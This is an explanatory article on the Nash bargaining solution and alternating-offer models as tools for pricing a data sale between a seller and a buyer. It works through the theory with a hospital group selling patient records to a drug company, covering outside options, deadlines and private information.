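# The Nash bargaining solution as a model of price negotiation between a data seller and a data buyer

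## How the Nash bargaining solution sets a price for data

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for dividing the gain from an agreement between two parties. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John Nash published the rule in 1950, and the cases he had in mind included wage talks between an employer and a union, and trade between a single seller and a single buyer. The rule uses what the deal is worth, what each side would have without it, and how strong each side is as a bargainer to determine a single division of the gain, and so a single price.

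Sales of data suit this kind of analysis because many datasets have no list price, so the seller and buyer have to negotiate a price. The data seller is whoever holds a dataset and can grant access to it, and the data buyer pays for that access.

### Why data so often has no list price

*DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected listings for 16,147 data products from nine online marketplaces. Sellers gave away 6,706 of them. Of the other 9,441, just under half (4,510) showed no price and left it to negotiation. This was true of all 447 listings on the Shanghai Data Exchange, 2,410 of the 4,396 on Datarade and none on AWS Data Exchange, so part of the pattern probably comes from the customs of each marketplace and has little to do with data itself. *What Is the Price of Data?* (2021) examined hundreds of thousands of listings and found fewer than 10,000 that both cost money and showed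 a price. The median price was a few thousand dollars, though some products sold for hundreds of thousands. The study attributed the missing prices to direct negotiation and to marketplaces that offer free data to attract their first customers.

Data is a non-rival good, meaning that one party can use or copy it without leaving less for others. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast a kilogram of rice, which only one person can eat, with a million labelled images, which any number of firms can use at once. A holder of data can still keep others out, for example by encrypting it, and could not sell it otherwise. Data is also expensive to collect and nearly free to copy. Its value depends on the buyer, so a set of skin scans may be worth millions to a company that tests cancer drugs and nothing to a supermarket.

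These properties make the usual pricing methods hard to use. A seller cannot base the price on the cost of producing one more copy, because that cost is close to zero. It also cannot easily base the price on the income the data will bring, because different buyers earn different amounts from the same file. As Sun and colleagues point out, comparison with similar products is the most workable method left, but marketplaces describe their products so differently that similar ones are hard to compare.

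The textbook price at which supply meets demand does not carry over to data either. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (2026) gives an example with one dataset and 100 buyers. One buyer has a budget of 2, the other 99 have a budget of 1.9, and each values the data at exactly its budget. At any price below 2, the richest buyer wants more than the one dataset on offer, so the market clears only at 2 or above, and the seller earns 2. At a price of 1.9, the other 99 buy too, and the seller earns at least 188.

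Non-rivalry also matters within a single negotiation. A hospital that sells access to its records still has them, so the price doesn't have to make up for their loss, the way the price of a house must make up for losing the house. The lowest price the hospital would accept can therefore be very low while the highest price a buyer would pay is very high, and it is hard to tell from cost or the market where between the two the price will land.

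### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to a feasible set, which is all pairs of payoffs the two sides could reach by agreement, and a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they receive if they never agree. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, observes that an agreement needs the consent of both sides, while either side can cause disagreement on its own.

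Suppose a hospital group wants to sell a dataset of patient records to a drug company. The data is worth V = 100 to the company, in any unit of money. The sale costs the hospital group c = 20 for removing names, legal review and delivery. This excludes the cost of collecting the records, which the hospitals have already paid whether or not they sell. Suppose for now that neither side has a fallback, so the disagreement point is zero for both.

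The hospital group's reservation price, the lowest it would accept, is 20, and the drug company's, the highest it would pay, is 100. At a price P, the hospital group gains P − 20 and the company gains 100 − P. These gains always add up to 80, which is the surplus, or the total value of the deal minus what both sides would have without it. The price affects only how the two sides divide the surplus.

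The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the Nash product, which is the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here the seller gains P − 20 and the buyer gains 100 − P, so the product is (P − 20)(100 − P). A price of 30 gives 10 × 70 = 700, a price of 50 gives 30 × 50 = 1,500, and a price of 80 gives 60 × 20 = 1,200. The maximum is at P = 60, where each side gains 40 and the product is 1,600.

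### Nash's four axioms

Why anyone should multiply the gains is far from obvious, and Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a reasonable solution ought to meet and showed that only one rule meets them all. In the form that Kıbrıs gives them, there are four:

1. Pareto optimality. The sides never settle on an agreement when another available one would make one of them better off and neither worse off.
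2. Symmetry. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both sides gain the same.
3. Scale invariance. A change in the units or the zero point of one side's payoffs does not change the actual deal. The price cannot depend on whether the company keeps its books in dollars or in euros.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the sides would pick some agreement from a large set, and the set then shrinks but still contains that agreement, they pick it again.

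The 1950 paper includes the third condition in its definition of a payoff and lists only the other three as assumptions about the solution.

Any rule that satisfies the four axioms picks the point where the product of gains is largest. The proof starts with any feasible set that meets the conditions in the next part of this section. Scale invariance allows both sides' payoffs to be rescaled so that disagreement is worth (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No point in the set can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the sides could move a little way from (1, 1) towards it and reach a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a larger set that is symmetric between the two sides and in which gains also never add up to more than 2. In this larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality together force the answer (1, 1). The original set is smaller and still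 contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives makes (1, 1) the answer there too.

Nash's axioms rest on the strong idealising assumptions that both people are highly rational, are equally skilled at bargaining, and know each other's preferences completely. The last assumption fits data sales poorly, because a seller often has little idea what a buyer will do with the file. The solution also depends only on the payoffs, so a sale of hospital records and a sale of shipping logs that offer the same gains and the same fallbacks must end in the same division. Kıbrıs reports this restriction to payoffs as a standing point of criticism.

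One can read the solution as a fair division that an impartial arbitrator might recommend to the hospital group and the drug company or, as Nash intended, as a prediction of the price they will agree on.

### When a solution exists

Nash required the feasible set to be compact and convex, and he considered only cases in which both sides could gain. A compact set is bounded and includes its own edges, which guarantees that a largest product exists. If the drug company's negotiator may spend any amount strictly below 50, no price gives the largest product, because 49.9 gives a larger one than 49, 49.99 gives a larger one than 49.9, and so on. If the negotiator may also spend exactly 50, that price gives the largest product.

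A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points also lies in the set. Convexity makes the best point unique. If the price can take any value, the set of feasible gains is convex, at least when both sides value money linearly, so that the tenth million is worth as much to them as the first. The feasible gains then form a triangle whose long side is the line on which the gains add up to the surplus.

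Rigid licence terms can make the set of possible gains non-convex. Suppose the hospital group's rules permit only two standard licences, one with a fee of 40 and one with a fee of 80. The gains are (20, 60) or (60, 20), with the hospital group's listed first. Both pairs have a product of 1,200, so the rule does not select one, and neither licence gives the sides equal gains, as symmetry requires. If the sides agree to toss a coin between the two licences, each expects to gain 40, and the product of the expected gains is 1,600. Nash allowed for such lotteries, and said that a fair bargain might consist of an agreement to let chance decide who benefits. Few hospital boards would sign a contract like that, but a side payment of 20 also gives each side a gain of 40. Discrete terms therefore cause trouble when the fee itself is fixed, but not when the sides can freely transfer money alongside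 the licence.

The theory does not need full convexity. *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution* (Qin, Shi and Tan, 2009) defines a weaker condition, log-convexity. It proves that, among two-player problems that meet some regularity conditions, the log-convex ones form the largest class on which the axioms still lead only to the Nash solution, including the version with unequal bargaining strength. Some well-known non-convex problems are log-convex, such as bargaining between two competing firms with different constant unit costs. The pair of fixed licences above is not, because it leaves two equally good answers.

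The requirement that both sides could gain is the one most likely to fail in a real sale. If the data seller's disagreement payoff is dS and the data buyer's is dB, the seller needs a price of at least c + dS and the buyer will pay at most V − dB. When V − c is smaller than dS + dB, no price works, because the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum. For example, suppose the drug company has a substitute dataset that would leave it with a net benefit of 30, and the hospital group has an offer from another company, open only if it turns this one down, that would bring it 55 after costs. The hospital group now needs at least 75, and the drug company will pay at most 70. Both are right to refuse the deal, even though the data is worth 80 more to the drug company than the sale costs the hospital group.

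### Unequal strength and the price formula

Symmetry is the axiom that one might most readily drop, since some negotiators have more patience, skill or urgency than others. Without it, Kıbrıs explains, the remaining axioms lead to a family of weighted Nash rules. Each side's gain receives an exponent before the multiplication, and the exponents add up to 1. Let the seller's exponent be w. The sides then choose the price that maximises

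(P − c − dS)^w × (V − P − dB)^(1 − w)

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives

w / (P − c − dS) = (1 − w) / (V − P − dB)

so the seller's gain stands to the buyer's gain as w stands to 1 − w. The two gains together make up the surplus, V − c − dS − dB. The seller's gain is therefore w times the surplus, and the price is

P = c + dS + w(V − c − dS − dB)

The seller recovers its cost, receives what it could have had without the deal, and takes a share w, its bargaining weight, of what is left. The ordinary Nash solution is the case w = 0.5. P is the total payment, whatever its form. In *Data sales and data dilution*, Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025) found that, of more than 3,000 data products on Datarade, 64% could be bought for a one-time fee and over 80% by subscription, with many sellers offering both. P will therefore often be the present value of a series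 of payments.

The table applies the formula to the hospital group and the drug company, with V = 100 and c = 20 throughout.

| Situation | dS | dB | w | Surplus | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternatives, equal strength | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 80 | 60 |
| Buyer has a substitute worth 30 net | 0 | 30 | 0.5 | 50 | 45 |
| Seller has an alternative worth 30 net | 30 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| Stronger seller, no alternatives | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 80 | 68 |
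| Stronger seller, buyer has the substitute | 0 | 30 | 0.6 | 50 | 50 |

When the two sides have equal bargaining power, the price changes by half of any change in the seller's cost of making the sale or in the data's value to the buyer. If the cost of anonymising the records rises by 10, the price rises by 5, because the two sides split the loss. If the data becomes worth 10 more to the company, the price also rises by 5. The price does not depend on what the hospitals spent collecting the records, so a group that spent 500 would charge the same as a group that spent 5. This is a limitation for a good whose main expense comes before the first sale, because one negotiated price may fall far short of the cost of producing the data, and the seller then recovers that cost only by selling to several buyers.

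Because data is non-rival, dS is easy to get wrong. An offer from a second drug company belongs in dS only if the present sale would rule it out, as an exclusive licence would. If the hospital group can sell to both companies, it receives the second company's payment with or without the present deal, so that income cancels out when calculating the group's gain from the deal.

The price of 45 comes from using the drug company's substitute, worth 30, as its disagreement payoff. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, object that economists have often naively treated outside options this way. An outside option is something a party can take only by walking away for good. At a price of 60 the company gains 40, so its threat to leave for a substitute worth 30 isn't credible, and on their analysis the price stays at 60. The substitute would affect the price only if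 it were worth more than 40 net; at 50, say, it would lower the price to 50. The figure of 45 is right if the company receives the 30 while talks drag on, for instance because it is already using the other dataset. Models of alternating offers, in which the sides take turns to propose, make this distinction precise.

The axioms do not determine the weight w. An analyst must estimate or assume it, and one who may choose w freely can fit any price between the two reservation prices. The weight is more useful when it helps to explain choices other than the price. *Bargaining over Data and Analytics* (2026) models Nash bargaining among a data seller, a buyer and an outside consultant. In the model, strong sellers are more likely to benefit from selling the data on its own, while weak sellers do better by bundling it with analysis or by selling to several buyers. Under some conditions, a seller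 also prefers an exclusive contract even though exclusivity lowers the total value, because the seller cares about its own payoff.

Differences in attitudes to risk can affect the price in the same way as differences in bargaining strength. The formula assumes that both sides value money linearly. Suppose instead that the hospital group is cautious and values a gain by its square root, so that a gain four times as large is worth only twice as much to it. Maximising the product now gives it a gain of about 26.7 and a price of about 46.7, the same as if its weight had been one third. Kıbrıs states the general result that, under the Nash rule, a side does better the more risk-averse its opponent is. Each side therefore has a reason to hide its caution. In his example of a game where both sides declare their own attitudes to risk, both do best by claiming to be risk-neutral, which restores the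 even split.

### A buyer with a limited budget: the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, has been the most disputed. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it and derived a different solution. Their solution is the best agreement that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would still accept.

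With no limit on the price, the hospital group and the drug company could each hope for the whole 80, so both rules give a price of 60. Now suppose the company can pay at most 50, although the data is still worth 100 to it. The Nash product rises all the way up to a price of 60, so the best the sides can do is to stop at the limit, and the Nash price is 50. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule the limit also shrinks what the hospital group could hope for. Its maximum gain is now 30, while the company's is still 80. Equal fractions require

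(P − 20) / 30 = (100 − P) / 80

which gives a price of about 41.8. Each side receives about 73% of its maximum: 21.8 out of 30 for the hospital group, 58.2 out of 80 for the company.

The two solutions disagree more sharply when the limit does not bind. If the company can pay up to 65, the Nash price is still 60, because the limit rules out only prices the two sides would not have chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky price is 48.8.

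Kalai and Smorodinsky defend their rule with a replacement axiom, individual monotonicity, which reflects a different idea of what a party may fairly complain about. It requires that when the set of possible deals grows and the other side's largest possible gain stays the same, a party must not lose. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the company's limit is 60, so that the Nash price is 60 and each side gains 40. The lawyers then find two new kinds of contract, one that gives the hospital group a gain of 30 and the company 76, and another that gives the hospital group 60 and the company nothing. Every old deal is still available, and the hospital group's largest possible gain has risen from 40 to 60, while the company's is unchanged. Yet the Nash solution moves to the contract with gains of 30 and 76, which leaves the hospital group with 10 less than before. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's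 rule, the hospital group's gain rises from about 26.7 to about 39.3.

In a data sale, though, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the buyer a strong motive to understate its budget, because any claimed budget below 100 lowers the price and a data seller can rarely check what a drug company is able to spend. Under the Nash solution, a claimed budget makes no difference unless it is below 60.

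## Models of alternating offers between a data seller and a data buyer

The Nash price of 60 for the hospital records is calculated from the two sides' gains, with the bargaining weight w taken as given. The calculation leaves out who made the first offer, what happened after a refusal and why the two sides stopped haggling. In 1953 Nash proposed filling these gaps by writing the negotiation down as a game with definite moves, finding its equilibrium and checking whether the result matches the formula. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys the games that economists built for this purpose and treats the games and the formula as complementary. Real negotiators rarely follow the rules of any one game, and a realistic game is often too cumbersome to use, but a simple one can show an analyst what numbers to put into the formula.

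### Rubinstein's game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known of these games in 1982. The hospital group names a price. The drug company either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and names its own price one round later. The two sides keep alternating in this way, with no limit on the number of rounds. Neither side has to stand by its earlier offers. If they never agree, both get nothing.

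A gain is worth less to each side the later it arrives. A discount factor is the value today of one unit received one round later. The hospital group's discount factor is d1 and the drug company's is d2. If d1 is 0.9, a gain of 40 next round is worth 36 to the hospital group now.

Without a further condition, almost any price could be an equilibrium of this game. If the hospital group always insists on 90 and the drug company believes it, the company's best reply is to pay 90, and the hospital group then has no reason to ask for less. The same reasoning supports a price of 30. But the hospital group's threat to reject any price below 90 is not credible. If the company offered 85, the hospital group would accept, because it would gain 65 now, while holding out for 90 would bring a gain of 70 next round, which is worth 63 today. Rubinstein therefore looked for a subgame perfect equilibrium,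 in which neither side would gain by departing from its strategy at any stage of the game, including stages that the two sides never reach.

Let x be the hospital group's share of the surplus when it makes the offer, and y its share when the drug company makes the offer. Each proposer leaves the other side with exactly what that side could get by refusing and waiting one round to make its own offer. This gives two indifference conditions:

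1 − x = d2(1 − y)

y = d1x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the share of a seller that proposes first:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1d2)

With both discount factors at 0.9, x is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. The hospital group gains 42.1 of the surplus of 80, and the price is 62.1. The drug company gains 37.9. If it refused, it could gain 42.1 a round later, which is worth 37.9 today, so it has no reason to refuse. If the drug company makes the first offer, the price is 57.9. A party's share increases with its patience. If the hospital group's discount factor falls to 0.8 while the company's stays at 0.9, the price with the hospital group proposing first drops to 48.6.

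### Why there is only one price, and no delay

The two conditions describe one equilibrium but don't rule out others. The survey gives a short proof, due to Avner Shaked and John Sutton, that no others exist. Let m be the smallest share the seller gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium when it proposes first, and let M be the largest share the buyer gets in any such equilibrium when the buyer proposes first.

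A buyer that refuses the seller's opening offer can get at most M a round later, which is worth d2M today. It therefore accepts anything better than d2M, and the seller can secure almost 1 − d2M, so m is at least 1 − d2M. Likewise, a seller that refuses the buyer's opening offer gets at least m a round later, which is worth d1m today. The buyer then cannot keep more than 1 − d1m, so M is at most 1 − d1m. Together these limits imply that m is at least (1 − d2)/(1 − d1d2). The same argument with "smallest" and "largest" exchanged shows that the seller cannot get more than this fraction, so its smallest and largest shares are equal.

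The two sides agree in the first round because delay reduces the value of the surplus. A surplus of 80 next round is worth only 72 today, so the hospital group can offer the drug company what it would get by waiting and keep the 8 that delay would have lost.

This is a weakness of the model as a description of real negotiations. Muthoo (2000), in an introduction to bargaining theory, gives the example of wage agreements reached only after a long strike. Binmore and his co-authors consider explaining such delays a central aim of models with private information, and said in 1989 that it was not yet possible.

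### From short rounds to the Nash solution

The first proposer's advantage shrinks as the rounds get shorter, because refusing an offer then delays agreement for less time. Long rounds may be an arbitrary assumption, since a drug company that has just refused an offer has no reason to wait a month before it replies.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome then approaches the Nash solution. Let rS and rB be the rates at which the seller and the buyer discount the future, measured per year or any other unit of time. As rounds become very short, the seller's share of the surplus tends to

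w = rB / (rS + rB)

This is the bargaining weight that the axioms left undetermined. If the hospital group discounts twice as fast as the drug company, perhaps because it is short of cash, it gets one third of the surplus, or 26.7, and the price is 46.7. The price approaches this value quickly as rounds get shorter. If the discount factor per round is 0.81 for the hospital group and 0.9 for the company, the price is 49.5 when the hospital group makes the first offer and 43.9 when the company does. With rounds a tenth as long, the two prices are 46.9 and 46.4.

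The product of gains appears because of the indifference conditions. With both discount factors at 0.9, the side that opens, whether the hospital group or the company, gains 42.1 and the other gains 37.9. Changing who opens multiplies one side's gain by 0.9 and divides the other's by 0.9, so the Nash product is about 1,596 in both cases. As rounds shorten, the two deals move closer together while their products stay equal to each other, so they converge on the price that maximizes the product. That price is 60, where the product is 1,600. When the sides are not equally patient, the same holds for the product with exponents on the gains.

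The weight is useful because an analyst can estimate it from something other than the price, such as each side's cost of borrowing. It does not measure bargaining skill. The survey warns against reading too much into it, because one can describe the same attitudes to time with a different discount factor and a different curve for the value of money, which changes the weights.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky also studied a game in which the sides don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small chance that the talks end for good. A regulator might ban the transfer of the records, or the drug company might cancel its project. The chance that the talks continue to the next round replaces the discount factor and is the same for both sides. As the risk of breakdown becomes small, the outcome approaches the Nash solution with equal weights, and the disagreement point is what each side would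 have after a breakdown.

### Rival offers and the outside option principle

Suppose another company offers the hospital group an exclusive licence that would bring it 30 after costs. The group can accept only by giving up the sale to the drug company, so the offer is an outside option. Treating the 30 as a disagreement payoff would give a price of 75.

In Rubinstein's game, with short rounds and equally patient sides, the price stays at 60, as it did when the drug company was the one with a substitute worth 30. If the rival offer is worth 50, the drug company has to match it, and the price rises to 70. The company has no reason to pay more, whereas treating the offer as a disagreement payoff of 50 would give a price of 85.

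This is the outside option principle, under which an outside option sets a minimum for a party's gain and otherwise has no effect. With longer rounds, a slightly smaller outside option is enough to affect the price. If both discount factors are 0.9, a rival offer affects the price once it is worth more than 37.9, and an offer worth 50 gives a price of 73 when the hospital group opens. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore and colleagues tested the principle against the conventional method and report that the principle predicted outcomes well by comparison.

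The effect of the 30 on the negotiated price depends on how the data seller would receive it. Suppose the hospital group earns licence fees from small customers while it negotiates, and must stop licensing to them when it signs an exclusive deal. Those fees arrive during the talks, so they belong in the disagreement point. Similarly, if a dispute over a subscription renewal interrupts access, the disagreement point is what each side earns during the interruption.

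Income after an accidental breakdown falls between these cases. If breakdowns occur at rate k and the seller discounts at rate r, the disagreement payoff in the survey's formula is k/(k + r) times what the seller would have after a breakdown. The table assumes short rounds and equal patience, and the alternative is worth 30 in every row.

| How the hospital group would get the 30 | Disagreement payoff | Price |
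|---|---|---|
| Only by walking away for good | 0 | 60 |
| After a breakdown, with k equal to r | 15 | 67.5 |
| After a breakdown, with r negligible | 30 | 75 |
| While talks continue | 30 | 75 |

A second interested buyer can be worth less to the seller than a firm offer. The survey compares several games with one seller, two buyers and a good that only one buyer can have, which for data means an exclusive licence. Suppose an exclusive deal with the rival would create a surplus of 50, compared with 80 for a deal with the drug company. If the hospital group announces its price to both companies and both can reply with offers, the price is close to 70. If it can only telephone one company at a time, the price is about 60, as though the rival did not exist. This is because hanging up would only start a new negotiation with the rival, in which the hospital group could expect to gain about 25.

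The principle also depends on when a party may leave. In the game above, a side can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Shaked found that if a side may leave after the other refuses its offer, there are several equilibria, and the threat "this is my final offer" works in some of them. Shaked had in mind markets where traders make quick, binding deals by telephone. Sloof (*Opting Out*, 2005) compared the two arrangements in an experiment. In theory, first proposers should get much more when they can leave after their offer is refused. The results confirmed this once the analysis allowed for a sizeable group of participants who disliked unequal outcomes.

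Two further results cast doubt on the principle. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different bargaining model, a discrepancy the survey calls worrying. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows that an option to sell elsewhere can leave the seller worse off when the buyer's valuation is private.

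Bounie, Dubus and Waelbroeck (2020), in *Market for Information and Selling Mechanisms*, study a case specific to data, in which a buyer that refuses an offer risks its competitor getting the data. A data seller offers consumer data to one of two competing firms. If the firm refuses, the seller makes an offer to the other, and keeps alternating between them until one buys. There is no discounting, so delay alone does not hurt the firms. The price equals the firm's profit with the data minus its profit when its competitor has the data instead. This is more than the firm would pay if a refusal left both firms without the data. Only the seller makes offers, which helps to explain why it can charge the full difference.

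### What the single price depends on

Rubinstein's result requires both sides to know what the deal is worth to each of them. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining* (2024), both sides know that the good is worth 0 to the seller and 1 to the buyer. When valuations are private, an offer also reveals something about the side that makes it. The next section covers repeated offers with private valuations.

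Both sides must also lose something from delay, and the form of that loss affects the price. Suppose that the hospital group makes the first offer, there is no discounting, and each round costs the hospital group 2 in legal fees and the drug company 3. The hospital group then gets the whole surplus, and the price is 100. If the fees are swapped, it gains only 2, and the price is 22. If the fees are equal, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the sides agree only after a delay. It seems unlikely that a small difference in legal fees would change a real price this much, so discounting seems the safer assumption for data sales.

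If neither side loses anything by waiting, the model may not predict a single price. *Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) gives an example in which only the seller makes offers and the talks can go on forever. Any division of the surplus is an equilibrium if delay has no cost, but if delay is costly, the seller gets everything, even if it is very impatient. With costly delay, a data seller whose customers can only accept or refuse its terms would charge the drug company the full 100.

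Another condition is that neither side can bind itself to a final demand at the last minute. Nash's 1953 game allows this. Both sides name a demand at the same time, and each gets what it asked for if the demands are compatible. Any price between 20 and 100 is then an equilibrium. To get a single answer, Nash assumed that the sides are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. As this uncertainty vanishes, the only equilibrium outcome with any chance of agreement is the Nash solution. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that negotiators can often make such commitments in practice. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, they can, but they may back down by accepting a penalty whose size they don't know in advance, and the talks sometimes fail.

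Other details of a data sale can also produce more than one equilibrium:

- Prices may move only in steps. If the hospital group and the drug company haggle in whole units over a surplus of 80, any division is an equilibrium once both discount factors exceed 0.9875. Binmore and his co-authors think that people usually judge amounts of money more finely than they judge patience, in which case the problem does not arise.
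- The sides may be able to hurt each other during the talks. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the payoffs in each round of disagreement depend on a separate game between the parties, and found that there can be several equilibria. A data buyer that keeps collecting the seller's public data during a dispute, while the seller decides whether to block it, would be in this position.
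- A third party may have to consent. In an example by Shaked with three negotiators and a discount factor of at least one half, every division is an equilibrium.

### Deadlines

A data buyer may need the records by a fixed date, for instance to file for drug approval. Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes show that if neither side loses anything by waiting until the deadline, whoever makes the last offer gets all the gains from trade. The other side would accept any final offer rather than get nothing, so the last proposer can reject every earlier offer.

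This result is less extreme when delay is costly. Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II*, solves the two-round game by working backwards. The buyer would take the whole surplus in the second round, so the seller has to offer the buyer d2, the buyer's discount factor, in the first round and keeps 1 − d2. The same method works for any number of rounds. The table gives the price when the hospital group makes the first offer and both discount factors are 0.9.

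| Rounds before the deadline | Last to propose | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | 100 |
| 2 | Buyer | 28 |
| 3 | Seller | 92.8 |
| 10 | Buyer | 47.4 |
| 11 | Seller | 75.3 |
| 50 | Buyer | 61.9 |
| 51 | Seller | 62.3 |

When the deadline is distant, the price is close to 62.1, the price in the game without a deadline. When the deadline is near, the price depends more on the order of offers than on anything else about the deal. The extreme prices that can result are unlikely in practice, because people tend to reject insulting final offers. According to Osborne and Rubinstein, many experiments with a single offer end near an even split or a two-thirds to one-third split.

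### Data that loses value as it ages

Many datasets lose value while the buyer and seller negotiate. The survey describes Binmore's method for games in which the available gains shrink over time in any pattern, not just at a constant rate. The method is to solve the game with a cut-off date and then move that date further and further away. If the game has a single equilibrium outcome, the solutions approach it.

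Suppose the records lose 10% of their value to the drug company every round, the cost of the sale stays at 20, and the sides don't otherwise mind waiting. The surplus is 80 in the first round, 70 in the second and 61 in the third. After 16 rounds of ageing, the data is worth less than the cost of selling it, so negotiation ends. Each proposer can claim the value that a refusal would destroy: the hospital group could claim 10 in the first round, the company 9 in the second, and so on. Both sides can work this out in advance, so they settle at once. The hospital group's claims add up to about 42.9, and the price is 62.9. The exact round in which the data stops being worth selling has little effect on the price, because the surplus left by then is tiny.

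With shorter rounds, the two sides' claims become almost equal and the price tends to 60. Ageing on its own therefore favours neither side, however fast it is, because a delay shrinks the gain that both of them are dividing. It does affect the price when one side is less patient. If the surplus shrinks at a steady rate a, this rate adds to both discount rates, and the seller's weight becomes

w = (rB + a) / (rS + rB + 2a)

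Suppose the drug company discounts at 5% a year and the hospital group at 10%. If the records keep their value, the hospital group's weight is one third and the price is 46.7. If the surplus instead shrinks at 20% a year, the weight is 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, and the price is 56.4. Fast ageing helps the less patient side because it puts the more patient side under time pressure too.

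## Models with private information about what the data is worth

The models so far fail when only the data buyer knows what the data is worth to it. Suppose the sale still costs the hospital group 20, and the group thinks the records are equally likely to be worth 100 or 40 to the drug company. The Nash price is 60 if the value is 100 and 30 if it is 40. If the two sides agree to apply the formula to whatever value the company reports, a company that values the records at 100 will report 40. It then pays 30 and gains 70, instead of the 40 it would gain by reporting truthfully.

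### What honesty costs

Economists call a bargaining procedure incentive-compatible if each side does best by reporting its private information truthfully, provided the other side does so too. Real negotiators don't report their values to anyone, but economists can still study them this way because of the revelation principle, under which an incentive-compatible procedure can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any bargaining game. A mediator could ask both sides for their true values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium.

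Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which both sides have private information. If we apply it to the hospital records, the data is worth either 100 or 20 to the drug company, and the sale costs the hospital group either 0 or 80, perhaps because of a privacy risk that only the group can judge. The four combinations are equally likely, and a sale is worthwhile unless the value is 20 and the cost is 80. Myerson calls a side weak if it would trade at many prices (a hospital group with a cost of 0 or a drug company with a value of 100) and strong if it would trade at few.

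Suppose the mediator sets the price halfway between the two reports. A weak hospital group that tells the truth sells for 10 to a strong company and for 50 to a weak one, so it expects to gain 30. If it claims a cost of 80, it sells for 90 half the time and otherwise makes no sale, so it expects to gain 45.

The mediator can remove this temptation by sometimes cancelling a deal between a weak side and a strong one. Let q be the chance that such a deal goes through, and let y be the weak side's gain from it. A weak side will be honest if

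0.5qy + 0.5 × 50 ≥ 0.5q(100 − y)

which simplifies to q ≤ 25/(50 − y). A strong side gains 20 − y, so it will take part only if y is at most 20. The largest possible q is therefore 5/6, at y = 20. One in six of these deals has to fail, even though both sides would gain from it.

### Two extensions of the Nash solution

Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended the Nash product to negotiations of this kind. They treat each version of a side, distinguished by what it privately knows, as a separate player. They then multiply the expected gains of all these players, each raised to the power of that player's probability. In the example there are four players, a weak and a strong version of each side, and each has an exponent of one half. Harsanyi and Selten maximised the product over the payoffs that certain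 equilibria of a bargaining game can produce. Myerson pointed out in 1979 that one could also maximise it over all the payoffs that incentive compatibility allows.

The mediator's plan with q = 5/6 gives a strong side no gain, so the plan's Nash product is zero. If neither side may ever trade at a loss, q = 1/2 and y = 0 give the largest product.

| Plan | Chance that a weak side and a strong side trade | Weak side's expected gain | Strong side's expected gain | Expected total gains |
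|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference, if both sides were honest | 1 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Largest total gains | 5/6 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Largest generalised Nash product | 1/2 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

When both sides knew everything, the Nash solution wasted none of the surplus. With private information, it loses a seventh of the possible gains in this model, partly because some deals must fail for both sides to report honestly, and partly because maximizing the Nash product protects whichever side is in a strong position.

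*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) derives a different extension of Nash's solution from three axioms. Two of them adapt Nash's scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The third, random dictatorship, replaces symmetry. It applies when each side would have an outstanding contract to propose if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and tossing a coin between the two contracts would be efficient. The coin toss must then be a solution for two equally powerful negotiators. Myerson also describes the solution as an incentive-compatible plan that is efficient and equitable in virtual utility, meaning payoffs adjusted for the need to keep other types from lying about their private information. In *Analysis of two bargaining problems with incomplete information*, Myerson (1985) recommends finding the feasible plans first, then the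 efficient ones among them, and only then asking which is equitable.

De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, compare the two extensions. A laptop maker and a chip supplier will share a profit of 9, 12 or 15 million dollars, depending on whether each has old or new parts. Each knows only about its own parts, but both will learn about the other's when production starts, so the contract can make the payment depend on both. The supplier dislikes risk, yet if the sides apply the ordinary Nash solution to each case separately, its payment varies between 3 and 5 million for no purpose. Harsanyi and Selten's solution pays it 4 million in every case, while Myerson's pays it 4.5 million if it has the new chip and 3.5 million if it has the old one.

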